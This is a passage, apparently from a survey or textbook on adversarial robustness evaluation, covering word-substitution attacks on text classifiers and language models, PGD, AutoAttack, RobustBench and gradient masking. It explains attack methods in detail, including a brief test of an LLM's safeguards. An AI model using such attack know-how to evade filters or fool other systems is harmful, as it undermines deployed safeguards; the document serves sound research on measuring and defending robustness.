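TextFooler would stop here, with three words changed. An evaluator who wants the smallest edit should then try undoing each change. Restoring "superb" raises the score to −0.1, so the label is still wrong and that change was unnecessary. Restoring either of the other words makes the label correct again, so two changes remain.

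The search made an unnecessary change because replacing a word with a close synonym may have little effect on the score, even when deleting the word shows that the model relies on it. Fazla and colleagues consider such changes a weakness of greedy search, so they use beam search, which develops several partly altered texts at once.

### Measuring the edit

The edit changes two of the review's 20 words, a share of 10%. The character edit distance is 9, since turning "moving" into "affecting" takes six edits and turning "quiet" into "muted" takes three. Dividing by the length of the longer text, 105 characters, gives a normalised distance of about 0.09. A similarity score compares the two texts' embeddings, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. As the human checks showed, a high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives.

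The query count measures how much computation the search takes, not the size of the edit. In the example, the evaluator runs the model once on the original, 20 times to rank the words, up to 150 times to test synonyms and three times to undo changes, which is at most 174 queries in total. Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about this length, with BERT as the classifier.

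One edit can change more words than another but a smaller share of the text. In the same tests, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in the short reviews, which average 20 words, and 6.1% in IMDB reviews, which average 215. That is roughly three words per short review and thirteen per IMDB review.

Average edit sizes over successful attacks can mislead, as they do for images, because they leave out the failures. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked several models on IMDB reviews. Among the reviews each model initially got right, a greedy search succeeded on 70% for DeBERTa and 90% for GPT-2. The successful attacks changed an average of 7% of the text for DeBERTa and 12% for GPT-2. The averages alone make DeBERTa look more fragile, even though the search failed on it more often.

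The share of tokens changed also depends on the search method and the edits it allows. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler changed 18.5% of the tokens to fool a BERT classifier, while the paper's own attack changed 5.1%. But its attack does not require edits to be grammatical, and one of them replaces a full stop with the letter "g". Some of the difference may come from these looser rules rather than a better search.

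To separate these effects, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divided attacks into four parts: the goal, the constraints on the text, the kind of edit and the search method. Their software includes 16 published attacks in this form, so an evaluator can change the search and keep everything else fixed. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, did this for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with one set of synonyms and constraints:

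| Search method | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rank words once by deletion, then substitute | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy, testing every word again at each step | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, keeping the best eight texts | 42.7% | 5,546 |

Beam search used about 29 times as many queries as the first method and succeeded on nine more reviews per hundred. An evaluator who used only the first method would have no estimate of the smallest edit for those reviews.

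### What an exact answer costs

To be sure that an edit is the smallest, the evaluator has to rule out every smaller one. If each of the 20 words in the review has 50 possible substitutes, there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 one-word edits. The 190 pairs of words give 190 × 50 × 50 = 475,000 two-word edits, and there are 142.5 million three-word edits. Yoo and colleagues give the total number of possible edits for W words with T substitutes each as (T + 1)^W − 1, which is about 1.4 × 10³⁴ here.

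If the evaluator tests all 1,000 one-word edits and none flips the label, at least two words must change. The greedy search found a two-word edit, so two is the exact minimum. Without this test, the greedy result is only an upper bound. If the search had ended with three words, the evaluator would also have to test the 475,000 two-word edits to find out whether changing two words was enough. The proof covers only the substitutes on the list, and a synonym that isn't on it might still flip the label by itself.

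It is also practical to test every text one character edit away from the original. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) did this with small classifiers, trying every insertion, deletion and substitution, which produced up to 85,686 versions of a single news article. One group of classifiers averaged 74.80% accuracy on the original texts, 62.07% under this exhaustive test and 62.20% under a search attack called Charmer, so Charmer missed hardly any errors. With two edits, the exhaustive test took too long to run and couldn't be used to check Charmer.

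### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Evaluators can avoid the combinatorial search by perturbing the embeddings and accepting vectors that match no token. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) allows each token's embedding to move by up to ε in an ℓp norm. Gradient attacks then work much as they do on images, and the smallest ε that causes an error can measure robustness. The paper trains on these perturbations because searching over real text would take too much computation.

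The drawback is that a tiny embedding perturbation that causes an error doesn't show that any small edit to the text would cause one. *MixAT* (2025) points out that the perturbed vectors generally don't correspond to any tokens. Someone running the model on their own computer can feed it such vectors, but a person typing a message can't.

Proofs in embedding space have a similar limit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* covers perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 per embedding value. This is at most a fifteenth of the distance between BERT-tiny's two closest tokens, so the certificates don't cover even one word swap. A larger radius could cover some swaps, but not added or deleted words, because these change the number of vectors. Embedding scales can also differ between models, so the same ε may be more demanding for one model than for another.

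### Certificates for edits to text

Evaluators can adapt randomized smoothing to text by replacing noise with random deletions. In *RS-Del* (2023), the evaluator makes many copies of the input, deletes each token in each copy with probability p, and takes the model's most common label across the copies. If an attacker substitutes r tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability pʳ, in which case the remaining text could equally have come from the original. In the worst case, every other copy switches to the wrong label.

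Suppose there are two labels and the correct one gets a share μ of the votes on the original text. After r edits, it keeps its majority as long as μ − 1 + pʳ is above one half. With μ = 0.98 and p = 0.9, the correct label is guaranteed at least 51.1% of the votes after six edits but only 45.8% after seven, so the certified radius is six edits. The same radius holds for insertions and deletions.

This protection requires the model to recognise the label from very little text. At p = 0.9, a copy of the 20-word film review keeps two words on average. *CERT-ED* (2024) develops such certificates for text classifiers, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses them. The latter estimates that ordinary smoothing takes about 2,000 runs of the model per input.

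Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid sampling by training the classifier so that one character edit can change the margin between the correct label's score and any other label's by at most 1. A text with a margin of 2.7 is therefore still classified correctly after any two edits. Computing the certificate takes about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for testing every one-character edit. The table shows the results for the news classifiers with 74.80% clean accuracy.

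| Character edits allowed | Certified accuracy | Exact accuracy | Accuracy under Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.80% | 62.07% | 62.20% |
| 2 | 13.93% | unknown | 46.47% |

With one edit allowed, the proof does not cover more than a third of the articles on which the model is robust. With two edits, the true accuracy could be anywhere between 13.93% and 46.47%.

The method applies to small convolutional networks that read one character at a time. It doesn't cover transformers, the design behind current language models. Their tokenizers group characters before the network processes them, and a standard transformer has no overall limit on how steeply its output can change. Smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used with larger models. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, certifies language models against synonym substitutions, but only for synonyms its method generates.

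### Smallest edits for current language models

Researchers seldom report the smallest edit for current language models. Recent work on word substitution often still attacks older classifiers. For example, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) attacks BERT and a convolutional network. When researchers test newer models, they usually report accuracy or success rates. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), whose targets include GPT-5-nano, limits one of its attacks to three added tokens and notes that one or two were often enough. Its main results, however, are accuracy, success rate and fluency.

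Some papers report the share of text changed. Belde and colleagues fooled Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 98% of the IMDB reviews it had initially classified correctly. Their greedy search needed 430 queries and changed 7% of the text on average, while a different method of choosing words had the same success rate but changed 10%. Both percentages are upper bounds on the smallest successful edit. Chen and colleagues report changing 1.1% of the text in a test of GPT-5.4-mini's safeguards, but one judge still rated 92.6% of the responses safe after the attack. The test therefore provides no upper bound for most requests.

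*Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (2026) comes closest to directly counting the edits needed to flip an output. It studies a model that predicts which exceptions a program should raise. It ranks the input tokens and substitutes them in order until a correct prediction flips, up to a limit of 30 tokens. Some predictions never flipped, which shows only that those particular substitutions failed.

Researchers can find the smallest edit exactly, even for a large model, when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) turned short lists of facts into sentences and asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, for a yes-or-no prediction. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the team could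 test them all and find the nearest one that changed the prediction. These changes aren't adversarial perturbations, because a different age or education can change the right answer. But the same method would work for edits that don't change the right answer, if there were few enough to test.

Mayne and colleagues also asked the models to name the smallest change that would flip their own predictions. No model found an exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any of the three tasks. Many of the proposed changes were too small to flip the prediction at all.

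Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and sentence pairs in the same way. Each doubling of model size raised the share of edits that flipped the model's own prediction by about 12 percentage points. Each model wrote its own edits, and the larger models were better at finding edits that worked, so the increase doesn't mean that larger models are less robust. Kalyvas and colleagues caution against treating the edits as the smallest possible.

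## Measuring accuracy under attack at a fixed budget

Finding the smallest perturbation for every input is often more than an evaluator needs. If the threat model limits perturbations to 8/255, the evaluator only has to find out whether any perturbation within that limit causes an error. A fixed-budget attack searches for one, and accuracy under attack follows in four steps:

1. Run the model on the unaltered test inputs. Count every input that it gets wrong as a failure.
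2. Run several attacks on each of the other inputs, all with the same budget.
3. Count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.
4. Divide the number of robust inputs by the number of all test inputs.

Step 3 combines the attacks' results input by input. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy under them was 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8%. The average, 48.8%, doesn't measure robustness, because an attacker can use whichever attack works. Even the lowest figure is too high, because some images that withstood that attack were misclassified under another. The model classified only 26.9% of the images correctly under all four attacks.

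### Projected gradient descent

The most popular fixed-budget attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With an ℓ∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Start from the original image or from a random image within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by a fixed step size η, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
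4. Cut back any total change larger than ε, and any value below 0 or above 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and check whether the model makes an error.

As a formula, each step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾))),

where L is the loss and P is the projection. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss instead of descending it.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 (out of 255), the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. With an ℓ2 budget, the attack moves along the gradient itself and shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget.

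The fast gradient sign method takes one such step, and a model can learn to resist that step without becoming robust. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) report that an ImageNet classifier trained on one-step attacks at 6/255 classified 48.55% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.08% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The same training at 4/255 gave 25.86% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, so the collapse between the two budgets was sudden.

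More steps don't guarantee a good search if the step size is wrong. For example, if a model errs only when one value rises by 4.5 to 5.5 units, and the loss peaks at 5, PGD with a step size of 2 goes from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. The gradient then points back down, so the search alternates between 4 and 6 and never finds the error.

### An adaptive step size

Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

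- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD goes back to the image with the highest loss so far. In the example, it would go back to 4 or 6 and take a step of 1, which would land on 5, where the model is wrong. APGD also adds momentum by carrying over part of the previous move. The evaluator only has to choose the number of steps.

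APGD was slightly stronger than PGD on average. Across 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Changing the loss had a much larger effect.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct label. The model computes each label's probability from the logits z as

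pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The gradient of the loss is then

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum covers the wrong labels. If the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes.

A model can appear certain just because its logits are large. In the pig example from the start, the logits were 4.1 for "pig", 3.8 for "airliner" and −2 for "teapot", which gives "pig" a probability of 57%. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the label of any image, but it lowers the probability of "airliner" here to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

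Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits made the attack far more effective without changing the model's answers. An adaptive step size doesn't fix this. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left the original model at 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while the full set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

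An alternative is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It doesn't saturate in this way, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme scale could cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". For the pig image, the loss is −0.3/6.1, or about −0.05. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −300/6,100, which is the same number, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly and positive when it doesn't.

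With the DLR loss, the 43 models' average accuracy under APGD fell from 54.00% to 48.53%. The plain margin loss lowered it almost as much, to 49.46%, but it did 21 points worse than DLR on one model and was never more than 5 points better on any.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks. All its settings are fixed, so evaluators who run it on the same model should get nearly the same result.

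| Part | Uses gradients | What it searches for | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | yes | any error | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | yes | a particular wrong label | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| Targeted FAB | yes | the smallest change to a particular wrong label | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| Square | no | any error, by random search | one run of 5,000 queries |

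The nine target labels are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 they include every wrong label, but on ImageNet they are only nine of 999. Targeting particular labels helps because an untargeted attack, which accepts any error, may keep pushing toward one wrong label without reaching it. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD with five restarts and 35.93% under the targeted version.

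Each part of AutoAttack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier parts, so the number of queries depends on the model. In tests by Scionis and colleagues at 8/255, AutoAttack used an average of 192 queries per image on a model that it reduced to 0% accuracy, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%.

### What AutoAttack did to published results

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The remaining model's result differed by 0.03 points from the reported figure, which its developers had obtained using 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant, a test that requires much more computation.

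The next table shows six CIFAR-10 defences from that study, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The "reported" column comes from each defence's own paper, and the other columns contain Croce and Hein's measurements. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD examples | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
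| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Replacement for softmax loss | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

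Adversarial interpolation had the highest accuracy of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, according to the papers' own results. Under AutoAttack, it was less accurate than plain training on PGD examples, a method from about two years earlier.

No single attack was reliable either. Cross-entropy APGD missed almost every error in the fourth model, and FAB found none in the last one. Targeted DLR was the most consistent. Accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack, but a gradient-free random search beat it on the last model.

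Randomised defences can give different answers to the same image, so Croce and Hein changed the procedure to average 20 gradients for each step and measure accuracy over five runs. They left out FAB for three of the six models because it stops at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct label. Seven of nine results were more than 10 points below the reported figures.

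For a few models, proofs show how much AutoAttack could have missed. A digit classifier had an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 93.32%, so a perfect attack could have lowered the result by at most 0.64 percentage points. But this model was trained to be easy to verify, and the gap may be larger for other models.

### The rules of RobustBench

Once a standard attack existed, a public ranking became possible. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budgets are the usual ones, including 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures. Developers must publish a paper describing their method and share the trained model with the organisers, but they need not make it public. The organisers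 may temporarily list a model they haven't received, marked as unverified.

They accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The model always gives the same output for the same input.
- The model doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The rules also exclude some useful methods, including randomized smoothing. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they value reliable results over including every kind of defence. They say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for the excluded models appears.

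AutoAttack can overestimate a model's accuracy under attack even when the model follows the rules. The software therefore prints a warning if Square, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all model prompted this warning. The model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square ran with 30 restarts instead of one. The leaderboard lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and ranks models by the lower figure.

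### The leading results, and a recent gap between attacks

In April 2026, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues still led the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. The best entries from 2023 had about 71%, the original PGD-trained model from 2018 had 44.04%, and a conventionally trained network had 0%. On CIFAR-100, a model from 2023 led with 42.66%. None of the 99 models on the CIFAR-10 list was dated later than 2024, so stronger ones may exist that nobody has submitted.

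MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already trained network, shows why the extra column matters. Its developers applied it to leading models, and each appeared to improve under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation removed the improvement.

| Dataset | Original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
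| CIFAR-10, 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse would rank first on both datasets if AutoAttack were the only measure. The automatic warning did not flag either CIFAR-10 entry, so it missed overestimates of 2.18 and 3.14 points.

For 83 of the 99 models on its list, RobustBench has no result lower than AutoAttack's, and for another 11 the difference is at most 0.13 points. For the other five, it ranges from 0.37 to 11.10 points. But the lack of a lower result may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack, and people are more likely to try one on a model near the top of the list.

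A single accuracy figure also hides differences between classes of image. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy under attack varied greatly among CIFAR-10's ten classes, and that ℓ∞ attacks were particularly effective against the "deer" class. Models with higher overall accuracy tended to vary less between classes.

### How rankings change with the budget

RobustBench compares models at one budget for each distance measure, but their ranking can change at other budgets. When Scionis and colleagues repeated AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, all under ℓ2. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

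Some changes in the ranking as the budget varies are expected. At a budget near zero, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, which is often lower for robust models. At a very large budget, the models classify few images correctly, so a handful of images can decide the ranking. Changes matter more at budgets that an attacker might plausibly use.

In one such pair, two CIFAR-10 models tested under ℓ2 had accuracies of 70.3% and 58.9% at the usual budget of 0.5, but the second model was ahead at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair under ℓ∞ that changed order beyond the usual budget, two ImageNet models with accuracies of 54.1% and 45.3% at 4/255. The usual budget therefore looks less arbitrary for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2, although the scores in the same paper suggest that more ℓ∞ pairs changed order than the one it reports.

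### Scoring the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by a score that covers all budgets, the Defense Optimality Index. To compute it, the evaluator finds the largest minimal perturbation that any model in the comparison has for each image. Together, these sizes describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The score is

score = (area under the model's robustness curve) / (area under the imaginary model's curve).

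The first two rows give the minimal perturbations, in units of 1/255, for the two models from the first section. The third model is new and gets nine of the ten images wrong before any attack.

| | Minimal perturbations | Sum | Score, two models | Score, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 20 | 59 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Second model | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 48 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
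| Third model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 60 | 60 | | 0.54 |

With two models in the comparison, the imaginary model's perturbations are 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20, which sum to 72. The first model's score is 59/72, or 0.82. Adding the third model changes the last perturbation to 60 and the sum to 112. The first model's score then drops to 0.53, although the model itself has not changed. Scores from different comparisons therefore cannot be compared, and Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed set of models to compare against.

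Every model's area is divided by the same number, so the order of the existing models doesn't depend on the set. In effect, the score ranks models by their mean minimal perturbation and shares that mean's weakness. The third model ranks first despite its 10% clean accuracy because it is extremely robust on one image.

Among real models, the one with the highest score is not always the most accurate at a fixed budget. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ score, 87.7%, had an accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255. Two other models scored about 84% but had accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8% at that budget. The top-scoring model must be more accurate than they are at some other budgets, most likely larger ones, which would be another case of accuracy curves crossing under ℓ∞.

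The score still requires choosing a distance, and models rank differently depending on the choice. The same model ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2. Another, trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranked in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th under ℓ∞.

### Reasons to keep a fixed budget

A whole-curve score counts robustness at budgets where the correct answer may no longer be clear. In the ten-image example, 29% of the first model's area comes from budgets above 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found unrecognisable images even at 8/255. Croce and colleagues say RobustBench uses established budgets meant to keep the true label the same, and they list excessively large perturbations among the faults of an earlier benchmark.

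A fixed budget also suits a developer who has trained a model for that budget, or an evaluator whose threat model already sets a limit. It measures accuracy at the budget that matters to them, whereas a larger area under the curve of accuracy against budget may come from budgets that nobody cares about. I see no advantage in replacing the fixed budget for these uses.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise almost all the images that AutoAttack produces at this budget. This matters for systems that include such a detector. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

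Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested models at perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They also asked people to spot altered images. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations and noticed larger ones more often, so the paper gives more weight to robustness at small budgets. Reporting several budgets is a sensible compromise because it shows whether the models' ranking changes within the plausible range and leaves out the extreme budgets that can dominate an area under the curve.

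### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text. An image encoder turns each image into embeddings, which the rest of the model uses. The evaluator has to state whether the attacker may change the image, the text or both, with a separate budget for each. It also matters whether the attack uses gradients from the whole model or only from the encoder.

Some of these models, such as CLIP, can perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying images into labels they were never specifically trained to recognise. The evaluator writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a pig", and the model chooses the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The similarities act as logits, so PGD and AutoAttack work as before, and the formula for accuracy under attack is the same.

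The result now depends on the sentences as well as the model. If a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to the "pig" sentence, 0.25 to "airliner" and 0.10 to "teapot", the attack has to close a gap of 0.02. Removing "airliner" from the list widens the gap to 0.17, and the same model looks more robust. A report therefore needs to include the list of labels and the wording of the sentences. The scale of the logits also matters, because CLIP multiplies the similarities by a large constant before it computes probabilities.

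Other vision-language models pass the embeddings to a language model, which answers questions or writes captions. An attack on the encoder alone can push the embeddings as far as possible from their original values. It needs no question or correct answer, and the altered picture can be tried on any model with the same encoder. But a large change in the embeddings may not change the answer, so a failed encoder attack is weak evidence of robustness. An attack on the whole model directly lowers the probability of the correct answer, but it has to run the language model at every step.

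Answers to questions about pictures often get partial credit. One common rule compares the model's answer with answers from ten people. It gives full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer, and a third of a point for each match below that. The evaluator can then keep the lowest score that any attack achieves on each question and average these scores. For example, four questions might have these scores:

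| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 67% |
| After the attack | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

If any credit counted as a correct answer, the same results would be 75% and 50%. Both versions are reasonable, but a score from one can't be compared directly with a score from the other.

Captions have no natural dividing line between right and wrong. CIDEr, a widely used score, measures how many word sequences a caption shares with captions written by people, and gives more weight to distinctive sequences. The evaluator can report the average score before and after the attack, or choose a threshold below which a caption counts as a failure. Neither method measures correctness directly, because a wrong caption such as "a man riding a cow" shares many words with the correct "a man riding a horse", while an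 accurate caption in unusual words may share few. A change in wording alone can lower the score after an attack, so someone has to check whether the captions still describe the pictures.

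## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

A model that still classifies 60% of the test images correctly under attack may be robust, or the attack may have missed images that would fool it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them looked robust because they made gradients useless to an attacker. Better attacks, within the threat models of the original papers, reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these defences and to 55% for the seventh. The remaining two both relied on adversarial training, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not refute their reported results.

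### Why gradient attacks fail

Gradient masking means that gradient attacks fail on a model although adversarial inputs exist. The usual causes are non-differentiable steps, randomness and vanishing gradients.

The output of a non-differentiable step jumps instead of changing smoothly. Suppose the model in the earlier one-number example, with score 4 − x² and starting point x = 1, first rounds x to the nearest 0.1. The boundary moves by at most 0.05, so the model is about as fragile as before. But the slope is now zero almost everywhere, as with the rounding step that made the CLEVER score misleading, so a gradient attack never leaves its starting point. Athalye and colleagues solve this by running the real model to get its output but ignoring the rounding step when they compute the gradient. At x = 1, this restores the slope of −2, which points towards the error.

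One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% at a budget of 0.031. When the team calculated gradients using a smooth substitute for the encoding, accuracy dropped to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

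Some defences change the image or the network at random each time they run. The gradient from one run may be wrong for the next, so attackers average gradients over many runs. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its developers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over a sample of those choices lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

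Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. If each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰. PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classification, has this problem. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 9% when the attack calculated gradients using a simpler approximation of the clean-up.

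A gradient may also be correct but hold only over a tiny distance. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero, so the scores jump when the image changes slightly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked this defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image. Their attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

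### Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of masked gradients, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist. Each item on the list would have revealed a flaw in some earlier evaluation, though the 2019 paper does not re-evaluate any defences. For several items, the evaluator compares two results and knows in advance which should be higher.

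Accuracy should reach zero at a very large budget, since a search with no size limit should always succeed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no model can do better than chance. If measured accuracy stays above chance at that budget, the attack is failing.

A defence that combines several networks through error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Its developers cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the 40% as evidence of masking, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, and no model can be 40% accurate on identical images. They removed a numerically unstable series of operations from the code, improved the attack in a few other ways, and lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

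Some robustness claims are implausible even when the attacker is limited to smaller changes. One defence was reported to classify over 75% of handwritten digits correctly when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to alter which digit people see. An attack on the complete defence succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

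An attack that reduces accuracy to zero when its size is unlimited may still work poorly at the budget of interest. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran attacks with no size limit on ten images per model. The attack on a defence based on random image transformations passed this test, but the defence's measured accuracy at the normal budget fell from 32% to 0% under a better attack.

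A failed test is also hard to interpret. On six published robust models, the unlimited attacks failed on between two and ten of the ten images, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That may be too harsh, because a search that gets stuck far from the original image can still work well within 8/255. Failing the test is a reason to try other attacks, but it doesn't show how much lower the accuracy would be under them.

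### Adding more steps

An attack has converged when further steps find few new errors. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this by doubling the number of steps. If accuracy clearly drops, the original run was too short. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some have needed a million.

One defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels. Its original evaluation used a ten-step attack, at a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and Tramèr and colleagues found that ten steps were clearly too few.

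| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
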